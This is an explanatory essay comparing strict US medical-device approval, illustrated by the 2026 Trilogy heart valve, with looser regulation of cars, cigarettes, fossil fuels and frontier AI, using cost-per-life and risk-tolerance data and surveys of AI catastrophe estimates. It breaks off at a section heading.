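# Strict Rules for Medical Devices, Loose Rules for Larger Dangers: Asymmetric Regulation and What It Implies for AI

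## What is asymmetric regulation, and how are medical devices approved?

Asymmetric regulation means holding some technologies to far stricter safety requirements than others, out of proportion to the harm each can do. Medical devices are among the strictly regulated technologies. Before a company may sell a new type of heart valve in the United States, it has to test the valve in patients and persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and devices, that the results are good enough. Carmakers don't need such permission to sell a new model; they certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards. US law also doesn't require AI companies to get a regulator's approval before they release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Yet cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and some AI researchers fear that future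 systems could do far more damage than any heart valve.

The Trilogy valve, which the FDA approved in March 2026, illustrates what the agency requires. It treats severe aortic regurgitation, a leak that lets blood flow back into the heart, in patients for whom open surgery carries a high risk. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2026), the maker, JenaValve, flexed the valve's metal frame 600 million times without a fracture, implanted valves in 24 sheep, and then treated 180 patients at 20 American sites between 2018 and 2022. The trial had no control group. Instead, JenaValve had to stay below two limits set in advance. Within 30 days, 26.7% of patients had a major complication, below the limit of 40.5%. Within a year, 6.2% had died, below the limit of 25%, which was derived from patients who had no valve replacement. However, about a quarter of the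 patients who had no pacemaker beforehand needed one within a month, and in wear tests the valve met its performance targets for only 150 million cycles, short of the 200 million required by an international standard. The FDA approved the valve despite these problems, so even its strictest approval route involves a judgement about benefit and risk.

### Control before sale and control after it

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation. A regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. A rule that makes companies test and publish but lets no one block a release doesn't meet the definition. Because the regulator can block a release, it can also dictate how firms run their tests. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the expense comes from the experiments and very little from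 the decision itself.

Regulation continues after a device goes on sale. In its approval letter for the Trilogy valve, the FDA (2026) ordered JenaValve to follow the surviving trial patients for ten years, and to track everyone who receives the valve in the first two years, or 2,000 people if that is more. The company has 30 days to report any death or serious injury that the valve may have helped to cause. It must also report how many valves it sells each year, so that the agency can calculate an accident rate. If JenaValve breaks these conditions, the FDA can withdraw its approval. This monitoring is called post-market surveillance, and it is backed up by recalls and lawsuits.

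Lawsuits are an important part of how medical devices are regulated. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) focuses on the tension between review before sale and liability after it, and cites an estimate that liability costs American device makers up to 3.8% of their revenue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's strictest review blocks many claims under state law. Makers of the simplest devices don't have this protection, so a product that skips review can face more legal pressure later. The threat of a lawsuit matters less, though, to a small firm that could escape a large judgment through bankruptcy.

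The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that the system's designers meant the two kinds of control to work together. But surveillance, recalls and lawsuits all start after an injury. They work when a recall can stop the harm from spreading and the company can pay for the damage.

### How the American device system works

From 1938 the FDA could act against adulterated or misbranded devices and inspect factories, but companies generally did not have to submit a device for FDA review before selling it. That changed with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which Congress passed after reports that an intrauterine contraceptive device had harmed thousands of women, according to Medical Design Briefs' *FDA Notes 40th Anniversary of Medical Device Amendments*. The law sorted all devices into three classes by risk, an idea that the FDA's *A History of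 Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States* traces to a committee President Nixon set up in 1970.

Sarata (2023), in *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a guide for the US Congress, gives an example of each class:

- Class I, low risk: an elastic bandage. The maker registers with the FDA, lists its products and reports accidents. Most Class I devices can go on sale without any review, according to the FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*.
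- Class II, moderate risk: a stethoscope. The FDA can add special controls, such as performance standards or a patient registry, and most of these devices need 510(k) clearance.
- Class III, high risk: a silicone breast implant. Most devices here, the Trilogy valve among them, need premarket approval.

A device's class can reflect a lack of information as well as danger. Even a harmless-looking new type of device starts in Class III by law, unless it resembles something already on the market. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* adds that the agency can put a device there because it lacks the information to judge whether lighter controls would be enough.

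To obtain **510(k) clearance**, named after a section of the law, a company picks a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and argues that its own product is substantially equivalent. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety question, and the company must supply data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Those data may come from laboratory bench tests alone. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not normally inspect the factory first.

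Most reviewed devices reach American patients this way. Sarata counts 3,173 clearances in 2017, or 82% of the devices the FDA's device centre cleared or approved that year. The weakness is that a predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and small differences add up along the chain. *Lifecycle Regulation and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices* (2022) traces a cancer-imaging program cleared in 2018 back to heart-imaging software from 1998, which the FDA had judged equivalent to devices sold before 1976. Some metal-on-metal hip implants also reached patients through similar comparisons, without clinical studies. The National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the route did not evaluate safety and effectiveness thoroughly. The heavy demands therefore fall on a small minority of products, and medical device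 regulation is not uniformly strict.

**Premarket approval** is for that minority. With no predicate for comparison, the application must rely on evidence about the device itself. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* divides the scientific part of the application into two sections. One covers laboratory and animal studies, including toxicity, wear and shelf life, and the other covers clinical investigations, including device failures and patient complaints. The company may not sell the device until the FDA finds the evidence sufficient, and it must go back to the agency before making any later change that affects safety or effectiveness.

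**The De Novo route** is for new devices that are not very dangerous. Such a device has no predicate, so it cannot get 510(k) clearance, and the law puts it in Class III by default. Since 1997, companies have been able to ask the FDA to move such devices into Class I or II. At first, a company had to fail a 510(k) comparison before it could ask, but Congress dropped that step in 2012. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the agency agrees if lighter controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Other companies can then use the device as a predicate when they seek 510(k) clearance for similar devices.

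### What the review costs, and the European alternative

The usual figures for the cost of bringing a medical device to market come from a survey by Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*. Companies reported spending an average of about $31 million to bring a 510(k) device from concept to clearance, including $24 million on activities linked to the FDA. For a device that needed premarket approval, the total was about $94 million, including $75 million linked to the FDA. Premarket approval took an average of 54 months from the first contact with the agency. The FDA's own figure for 2009 was 284 days, but it counted only the time after the application arrived.

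These figures come from a survey of 204 companies, mostly small and early-stage, with a median of 33 employees. Two industry associations supported the survey and sent it to their members. Only a minority replied, and firms with a grievance had more reason to do so. The paper acknowledges this possible bias and discloses some industry ties. An accounting firm checked the calculations but did not assess the method. A company would presumably save less than $24 million if the FDA disappeared, because a careful firm would still run some of the tests that money paid for. The figures are decent evidence that review is a heavy burden for a start-up with a novel product, but much weaker evidence of what a large manufacturer pays to clear a new model of stethoscope.

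In the 2010 survey, the same companies reported that Europe was far quicker, taking 11 months from first contact for their higher-risk devices. Europe has no central agency that approves devices. Manufacturers certify the lowest-risk products themselves, and private organisations called notified bodies review the rest. Devices that pass get a CE mark, which allows them to be sold across the European Union and some neighbouring countries. Trilogy had its CE mark in 2021, according to Medical Device Network, five years before American approval. Faster access brought well-documented risks, though, and the European route has largely ceased to be easy since a stricter regulation took effect in May 2021. In a later survey by the consultancy BCG, 89% of companies said they would put US approval first from then on.

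### Two kinds of mistake and two sizes of harm

A regulator with a veto can make two kinds of error. It can let a harmful or useless product onto the market (a false approval), or it can refuse or delay one that would have done more good than harm (a false rejection).

| | Regulator allows it | Regulator refuses or delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Product does more good than harm | Patients benefit | False rejection |
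| Product is harmful or useless | False approval | Patients escape the harm |

Requiring more evidence usually makes false approvals rarer and false rejections more common. Patients can also miss out on devices that no regulator ever sees because, as Sarata notes, a company may never build a device if development costs too much.

Trilogy shows how hard it can be to fill in the table. If the valve works as well in ordinary use as it did in the trial, some Americans died or stayed ill unnecessarily between 2021 and 2026, and the delay counts as a false rejection. But the trial was still enrolling patients in 2022, and JenaValve's application has a filing date of June 2025. Some of the delay was needed to find out whether the valve worked, and some may have been due to the company's own timing.

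How much either mistake matters depends on the size of the harm. Bounded harm is limited damage from which society recovers. It can still be enormous, as with road deaths. Congress passed the 1976 law in response to bounded harm, after a contraceptive device had injured thousands of women. Unbounded harm is damage that could end or permanently cripple civilisation, so that nobody could repair it or learn from it and change the rules afterwards.

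On this scale a heart valve is a low-risk technology, although the FDA puts it in its highest class. The FDA ranks devices by the harm they can do to the patient or user, and a failing valve can kill the patient. The worst case for society is a defective model in some thousands of people, which doctors would detect and the maker would withdraw. A device can also pose little risk to each user but do more harm across society. Babic (2024), in *Comment on "The Regulation of Medical AI"*, gives the example of phone apps that detect a high heart rate. Regulators tolerate a false alarm because it only sends one user to a specialist, but millions of false alarms cost taxpayers a lot. Device rules mainly address risk to the individual, and can miss harms that only become significant when added up across many users.

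### What it could mean to extend device rules to AI

People who cite medical devices in arguments about AI may want different things. Some want AI regulated just as strictly, with mandatory tests and a regulator who can block release. Carpenter and Ezell recount that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked Congress in 2023 for an "FDA-like regulatory regime".

Others conclude from the same history that strict regulation has serious drawbacks and that AI should be regulated less strictly. They can point to Rogers, who found that moving established types of device to a lower regulatory class led to more innovation and no increase in severe adverse events. But those devices had been on sale for years and their failures could do only limited harm, so the result carries over poorly to a new technology whose failures might do far more.

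Regulators could also keep the principle behind the three classes, that strictness should rise with risk, but measure risk by the worst case for society. Most AI software would then need little or no review. But the developer of a transformative AI system, one that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, might have to prove more than JenaValve did, because there may be no way to recall the system.

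## How unequal are the risks that regulators accept?

Researchers can measure how unevenly a society treats risk by comparing what it spends to prevent a death from different causes, or by comparing how much risk its regulators leave in place. The classic study of spending is *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), which compared 587 ways of saving lives in the United States, including medical treatments, road safety measures and limits on toxic chemicals.

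### The price of a year of life

The team reviewed about 1,200 documents, mostly journal articles and government analyses of regulations, and kept the 229 that met its criteria. It divided each measure's net cost (its cost minus any savings) by the years of life saved. Because the original analysts had used different methods, the team adjusted their estimates to fit common definitions where it could.

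| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

The median toxin control cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical measure. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

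Tengs and John Graham, a co-author of the 1995 study, then examined how many lives are lost because of this spread. They gathered data on 185 measures and estimated how widely each was used. According to a summary that Tengs wrote for the NCPA, a free-market think tank, the same money could have saved about twice as many years of life if it had gone to the most cost-effective measures. Graham put the loss at 60,000 American lives a year and called it "statistical murder."

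The law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected to that phrase. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, she argued that the data did not show federal regulation killing anyone, and that the research relied on contested moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. Some of the costliest pollution controls in the data had never been proposed, let alone adopted, by any government agency, so dropping them would free no money. In *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, Tengs defended the main finding that moving money to cheaper measures would save more lives, but accepted that nobody could know whether the measures in the follow-up study were representative.

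The two sides also disagreed about discounting, which values a life saved in the future less than one saved today. At 5% a year, a death prevented in 30 years counts for less than a quarter of a death prevented now. Carcinogens take years to kill, so discounting makes rules against them look more expensive. *A Review of the Record*, Morrall's earlier comparison of 44 federal rules, reported costs from $100,000 to $72 billion per life saved. Heinzerling's *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* traced much of that range to discounting and to Morrall's own lower estimates of the risks. In the 1995 study, though, the gap between toxin control and injury reduction was nearly sixtyfold, while discounting at 5% over 30 years would make a toxin rule look only about four times as expensive.

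The imbalance is probably real, but the claim of 60,000 deaths a year is much weaker. The study's medical figures also cover treatments and screening, not the FDA's review of new products, so we can't tell from them whether that review is too strict for medical devices.

### The limits that regulators have written down

Some regulators publish the level of risk they will accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, risks in the top band are unacceptable and those in the bottom band are broadly acceptable. A company may run a risk in the middle band only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means that further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE first developed the scheme for nuclear power stations and extended it to other industries in *Reducing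 Risks, Protecting People*. The limit for workers is close to the risk that people in the most dangerous jobs, such as quarrying and deep-sea fishing, already faced.

| Regulator and subject | Limit or target | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 | Chance of death per worker per year |
| HSE, members of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Chance of death per person per year |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of death per person per year |
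| HSE, large accidents | 1 in 5,000 | Chance per year that one site has an accident killing 50 or more |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), people near a reactor | 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million | Chance of prompt death per person per year |
| NRC, reactors | 1 in 10,000 | Chance of core damage per reactor per year |
| US and European aviation regulators | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Chance of each type of catastrophic failure per flight hour |
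| US Environmental Protection Agency, contaminated sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of an extra cancer per person over a lifetime |

It makes a large difference whether a risk is stated per year or over a lifetime. A British worker exposed to the maximum accepted risk for 45 years would have a 4% chance of dying from it. The loosest American figure for contaminated sites, 1 in 10,000 over a 70-year life, works out at 1 in 700,000 a year, which is 70 times stricter than HSE's limit for the public. The comparison is rough because the American figure counts cancers rather than deaths, and many patients survive. According to the Open University, a one-in-a-million estimate of this sort is an upper bound, and the true risk is probably lower and may be zero.

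The aviation figure looks like the strictest of all because it applies to each type of failure separately. When regulators set it, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators therefore set a target of one serious accident per 10 million flight hours for all system faults together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target among them.

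The FDA has no general number like these for medical devices, because a patient takes on the risk of a device in return for a benefit. The 25% ceiling on deaths in the Trilogy trial made sense only for people with a severe heart condition, and would be far too high for a contact lens.

### Cigarettes and e-cigarettes

The FDA, which reviewed the Trilogy valve, also regulates tobacco, where cigarettes have an easier path to market than e-cigarettes, which are newer and less deadly. The 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes lets any cigarette already on sale in the United States on 15 February 2007 stay on the market without review. The manufacturer of a new product has to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account both smokers who might switch to it and non-smokers who might take it up. Products that are substantially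 equivalent to an older one can use a separate route, much like 510(k) clearance for devices. A cigarette maker can use this route to sell a slightly altered cigarette, but an e-cigarette maker generally can't, because few comparable products were on sale in 2007.

The FDA extended these rules to e-cigarettes in 2016. Companies later applied to sell millions of products, counting each flavour and strength separately, and by July 2025 the agency had authorised 39. Cigarettes kill about 480,000 Americans a year, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The FDA can restrict what goes into them, but the 2009 law forbids it from banning all cigarettes.

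We have no equivalent death toll for e-cigarettes, because they have not been widely used for long enough to reveal their effect on cancer or heart disease. Their vapour contains far fewer of the toxic chemicals found in smoke. They also help some smokers to quit. The Cochrane review *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson et al., 2025) found that about four more people in every 100 gave up smoking with nicotine e-cigarettes than with patches or gum. But 1.6 million American school pupils were using e-cigarettes in 2024. An outbreak of lung injuries in 2019 and 2020 also killed 68 people, although investigators linked it mainly to an additive in illicit cannabis products.

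A regulator could reasonably reject many of these applications to protect teenagers. But a system that never requires the most harmful product to pass the test is hard to defend on grounds of risk. The law has less effect in practice, however, because shops sell many e-cigarettes that the FDA has never authorised. A smoker who wants to switch can usually find one, but its contents have had no official review.

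### Nuclear power and fossil fuels

The imbalance in electricity is easier to measure. Hannah Ritchie's compilation for Our World in Data, *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* (2020), gives deaths from accidents and air pollution for each terawatt-hour, roughly the yearly electricity use of 150,000 people in the European Union:

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
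| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of the eventual death toll from Chernobyl vary from a few hundred to about 60,000, and Ritchie used a low one. But nuclear plants have generated close to 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even the highest estimate would raise the rate only to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, a fortieth of the rate for coal. In an advocacy paper, *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that a Soviet coal plant producing the same electricity as Chernobyl would have killed far more people than the accident did.

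The coal figure comes from older European plants and is too high for a modern plant with good filters. *Mortality Risk from United States Coal Electricity Generation* (Henneman et al., 2023) attributes 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to pollution from coal plants, but only about 1,600 of those deaths occurred in 2020. By then, filters and plant closures had removed most of the harm. US regulators did eventually deal with coal, but decades after they had imposed much stricter safety demands on reactors.

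#### The cost of building fewer reactors

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to count the lives lost when countries stopped building reactors after Chernobyl. Their estimate has three parts:

1. They compared the growth in nuclear plants before and after 1986, and concluded that the world has 389 fewer than it would otherwise have had. Almost all of the missing plants would have been in democracies.
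2. Using satellite images from 2001 to 2020, they found that haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15% after a nuclear plant began operating. They converted this into a fall in fine particles, then into longer life expectancy for the people nearby. Each plant saved about 816,000 years of life.
3. Multiplying the two gives roughly 318 million years of life lost worldwide, including 141 million in the United States.

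Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the total literally. The draft is preliminary, the satellite data begin 15 years after the accident, and the total leaves out any meltdowns that the extra plants might have had. The first step is the weakest because it attributes the whole slowdown to Chernobyl, even though American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s. The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. The National Research Council calculated in 2010 that replacing America's 104 reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra early deaths a year, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*.

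Makarin and colleagues also found that nuclear power itself became less safe in countries that stopped building reactors. These countries kept their old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents. As with cigarettes, obstacles to new products helped keep more dangerous old ones in use.

#### How far is regulation to blame?

These lost years of life are an argument against strict regulation only if regulation stopped plants from being built. Makarin and colleagues put much of the blame on lobbying by fossil fuel interests, but they also describe how safety rules raised costs. American regulators often changed their requirements while a plant was under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. The draft also cites an estimate by the American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, that regulation costs the average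 plant about $60 million a year. For a large reactor, that is less than one cent per kilowatt-hour. This matters for an old plant competing with cheap gas, but it can't explain why new reactors cost so much to build.

The argument therefore depends on construction costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that most of the increase in these costs at American plants between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision on site. Safety rules were one cause among several, along with falling productivity. People who blame regulation can reply that builders needed many of those engineers and supervisors to satisfy the regulator. However, *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) found that costs also rose in France, where a single state utility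 built standard designs under much steadier rules.

Local politics may matter too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that political conditions in American states correlate with the cost and building time of nuclear plants, but not of coal plants. This fits the idea that opponents can use the approval process to cause delay, although a correlation cannot prove it. Regulation very likely made American reactors considerably more expensive, especially when the rules changed during a project. But nobody has isolated regulation's share of the added cost well enough to say how many more reactors utilities would have built under looser rules, which limits the use of nuclear power as a warning about regulating AI.

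### Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI

No regulator has set a numerical limit on the risk that AI causes unbounded harm, and there is no record of past cases from which to calculate that risk, so estimates rely on opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues, and remains the main source of researchers' probability estimates. The same group repeated the survey in 2024, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark.

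Each researcher answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Version of the question | Median answer | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

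The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Answers to the first version also varied widely. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Estimates were lower in a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite. The median AI expert there put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predicting world events) put it at 0.38%.

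Only 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part, and worried people might have been more willing to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because many questions seemed to come from a "doomer" perspective. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defends it in its *FAQ* by saying that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of those who started reached the end. The median was still 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. That is good evidence that the sample was not dominated by activists, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

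*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a larger and slightly later survey, did not ask for probabilities. It surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, and only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry. More chose malicious use, misinformation or job losses. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for a probability hides how uncertain researchers are. The two surveys are compatible, since a person can believe that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

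Some of the people building frontier models give higher numbers. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). *An Anthropic exit becomes an extinction debate* (Mink, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, responded with a personal estimate that the chance of extinction is above 10%. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) adds that Hubinger was referring to the next decade and considered current models low-risk. Hubinger has seen far more of these systems than most forecasters, but the estimate is still one person's judgement.

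Most of the other figures in this comparison are better supported than forecasts of AI catastrophe, because AI forecasters have no agreed model and no record of past catastrophes to check one against. Researchers can estimate deaths from coal by comparing people who breathe more and less of its pollution. Engineers calculate the chance of core damage by listing the ways pumps, valves and power supplies could fail and combining the failure rates. These models can also be wrong. Five power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the NRC's target of one in 10,000. But engineers can check their models against that record, and after each accident they corrected faults that the models had missed.

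With that weakness in mind, the AI estimates can be put into the same unit as HSE's limits by spreading each one evenly over its period:

| Estimate or limit | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|
| Hubinger, above 10% within a decade | More than 1 in 100 |
| Median AI researcher, 5% within 100 years | 1 in 2,000 |
| HSE's limit for members of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
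| HSE's broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The researchers' figure includes permanent disempowerment as well as death, so it isn't exactly comparable with HSE's limits. The median researcher's estimate implies that AI exposes everyone to about five times the maximum risk HSE would let a factory impose on its neighbours. The superforecasters' estimate is below that limit but roughly 50 times the level HSE considers broadly acceptable, so a British company imposing that risk would have to keep reducing it as far as reasonably practicable. HSE also has a separate limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, but no category for accidents that kill everyone.

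## Why do regulators accept little risk from some technologies and much from others?

Regulators are often strictest with the safer product, as they are with e-cigarettes and nuclear power, so the size of the danger can't explain the pattern. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. Four help explain why officials are strict with new products whose victims are easy to identify. The fifth concerns disasters that have never happened, which governments tend to neglect.

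### Unequal blame

When a drug injures someone, reporters can interview the family and Congress can ask who approved it, but the family of a patient who dies because the FDA has not yet approved a drug may never hear that the drug exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the agency, argues that officials therefore prefer to delay. Nobody can sue a reviewer for negligence, but a hostile hearing can damage a career. Manufacturers seldom complain about delays because, according to the Cato Institute's *FDA's Dr. Nos*, they hesitate to antagonise the FDA or alarm their own investors. A mistaken rejection can therefore last for years, whereas injuries from a mistaken approval lead to complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews.

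The most famous evidence for this theory comes from a speech that Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, gave to the National Press Club in Washington on 29 October 1974. Schmidt said that, as far as he could find, no congressional committee had ever investigated the FDA for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. The economist Henry Grabowski quoted the speech in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976), and critics of the FDA have repeated it since.

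Schmidt had just been through such a hearing. In August 1974 two Senate subcommittees under Edward Kennedy questioned the agency for two days (transcript in U.S. Senate, *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74*, 1974). Schmidt's written statement promised that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety." J. Richard Crout, who headed the FDA's drug bureau, told the senators that no responsible manager wanted "another thalidomide" on their conscience. He also said that procedure had favoured refusals in the 1960s, because a medical officer could sign a refusal but an approval needed the commissioner's signature.

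But some evidence from the same hearing fits the theory poorly. Eleven current and former FDA employees testified that their superiors questioned their judgement only when they recommended against approving a drug. Richard Merrill, who became the agency's chief lawyer the following year, recalled in an FDA oral history that reviewers had complained of pressure to approve drugs without good evidence. So Congress may have pushed the FDA towards refusal while managers pushed their own staff towards approval. In his opening remarks, Kennedy also mentioned complaints both that the FDA was too slow and that it was too lax.

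Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, gives a more direct example of defensive delay. His team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. The FDA still approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the application arrived, so the supervisor's caution delayed patients' access by only weeks.

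Schmidt's description of Congress is also out of date. In the late 1980s AIDS patients protested against slow approvals and won faster access to experimental drugs. At a Senate hearing in the Congress that began in 2025, the committee chairman, Bill Cassidy, complained that bureaucracy had delayed new medicines and devices. The FDA is now often criticised both for moving too fast and for moving too slowly. Citeline's *Memo To US FDA* quotes an adage that the agency has only those two speeds, and warns officials not to take contradictory criticism as proof that they have the balance right. The FDA probably still gets more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one, but the difference is smaller for diseases whose patients are numerous, organised and angry.

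### The agency's reputation

Blame matters to the FDA partly because the agency depends on its reputation. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of American drug regulation, Carpenter (2010) argues that this reputation is the main source of the FDA's power and one of the main limits on it. Companies, doctors, judges and politicians defer to an agency they believe is competent. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked for the government and in private practice, wrote in 1970 that hardly one judge in a hundred would rule against the FDA once it had called a product dangerous.

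The FDA won much of this standing by refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because the manufacturer had not tested it adequately, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, points out that luck played a part. Some 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets, and women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies. Congress greatly strengthened the FDA's powers in 1962.

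Concern for reputation favours caution because the FDA publicly admits a mistake when it withdraws an approved drug, whereas it can end a delay at any time. But the agency can also lose respect by being slow. Carpenter's earlier article *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient organisations and more press coverage. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, since fear of blame for approvals alone would not produce that difference.

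The theory is weak because it can explain almost any decision. It can explain a quick drug approval as the agency protecting its reputation among patients, and a delay as the agency protecting its reputation among scientists. *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praised the history but found it less useful on "what makes regulators tick."

Recent events also suggest that reputation constrains the FDA less than it used to. Axios' *The FDA's self-fulfilling prophecy trap* (2025) reported critics' fears that the agency was losing its status as the world's most respected drug regulator. The campaign group Public Citizen reports that the FDA refused to review a new flu vaccine, then reversed that decision within days. It also counts about 20 rejections or refusals of rare-disease drugs in the eight months to March 2026, while the agency approved another product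 based on published case reports and a literature review. An agency anxious to look competent would be unlikely to make these decisions, so the aims of its leaders must matter too.

### Old risks and new risks

Neither blame nor reputation explains why an old product often escapes the test that its new competitor has to pass. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, attributes this to the way Congress writes laws. Huber, an engineer and lawyer, published a longer version the same year as *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation*. Congress usually makes an agency screen new products before sale, but only lets it set standards for old ones. The two procedures treat the same uncertainty in opposite ways:

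| | New product: screening | Old product: standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who must supply the evidence | The company, to show that the product is acceptable | The agency, to show that the risk is significant |
| What happens if the evidence is poor | The product stays off the market | The product stays on sale |
| Who gains from delay | Makers of existing products | Companies that would have to pay for improvements |
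| Whether the law limits the cost to industry | Rarely | Almost always |

Two Supreme Court cases show how far the law protected existing hazards from regulation. In 1980 the Court blocked a workplace limit on benzene, which causes cancer, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not shown a significant risk at the levels in question. In 1981 the Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that, by the same agency's estimate, would still leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease. The law required a "feasible" standard, and a stricter one would have cost the industry too much. By contrast, the FDA could refuse to approve a new food additive simply because nobody had proved it safe.

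Schmidt described the same problem from the regulator's side in his 1975 testimony, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Oversight of Administrative Agencies* (1976). About half a million nonprescription drug products were on sale, many of them under an exemption from review. The FDA could challenge them only through individual lawsuits, and a company could force the agency to start again by changing the formula or the label. Between 1938 and 1962, meanwhile, Congress had introduced pre-sale checks for new drugs, pesticides, food additives and colourings.

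Huber thought Congress preferred this arrangement because it provoked little political opposition. Rules for an existing product anger the companies that make it and the customers who are used to it. If a screening rule keeps a new product off the market, consumers don't know what they have lost. In Huber's example, a company will not submit a harmless pesticide for approval if its safety tests cost $20 million and it can earn only $19 million.

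This explanation fits cigarettes well, but it has exceptions. Cars and aircraft, two of Huber's own examples, are almost the same age, but aircraft need approval while cars have to meet standards. Congress also sometimes orders a review of old products. After 1962 the FDA re-examined prescription drugs already on the market and removed more than 700 of them because they didn't work. And a new technology needs approval only if an existing law requires it, and no law did for general-purpose software.

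Huber's conclusion that this bias makes life more dangerous also depends on the premise, stated explicitly in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law*, that new technologies are on average safer than the ones they replace. That is plausible for cars and power stations, but an average is weak evidence about a new technology whose worst case is far worse than any before it.

### Fear, choice and harmful acts

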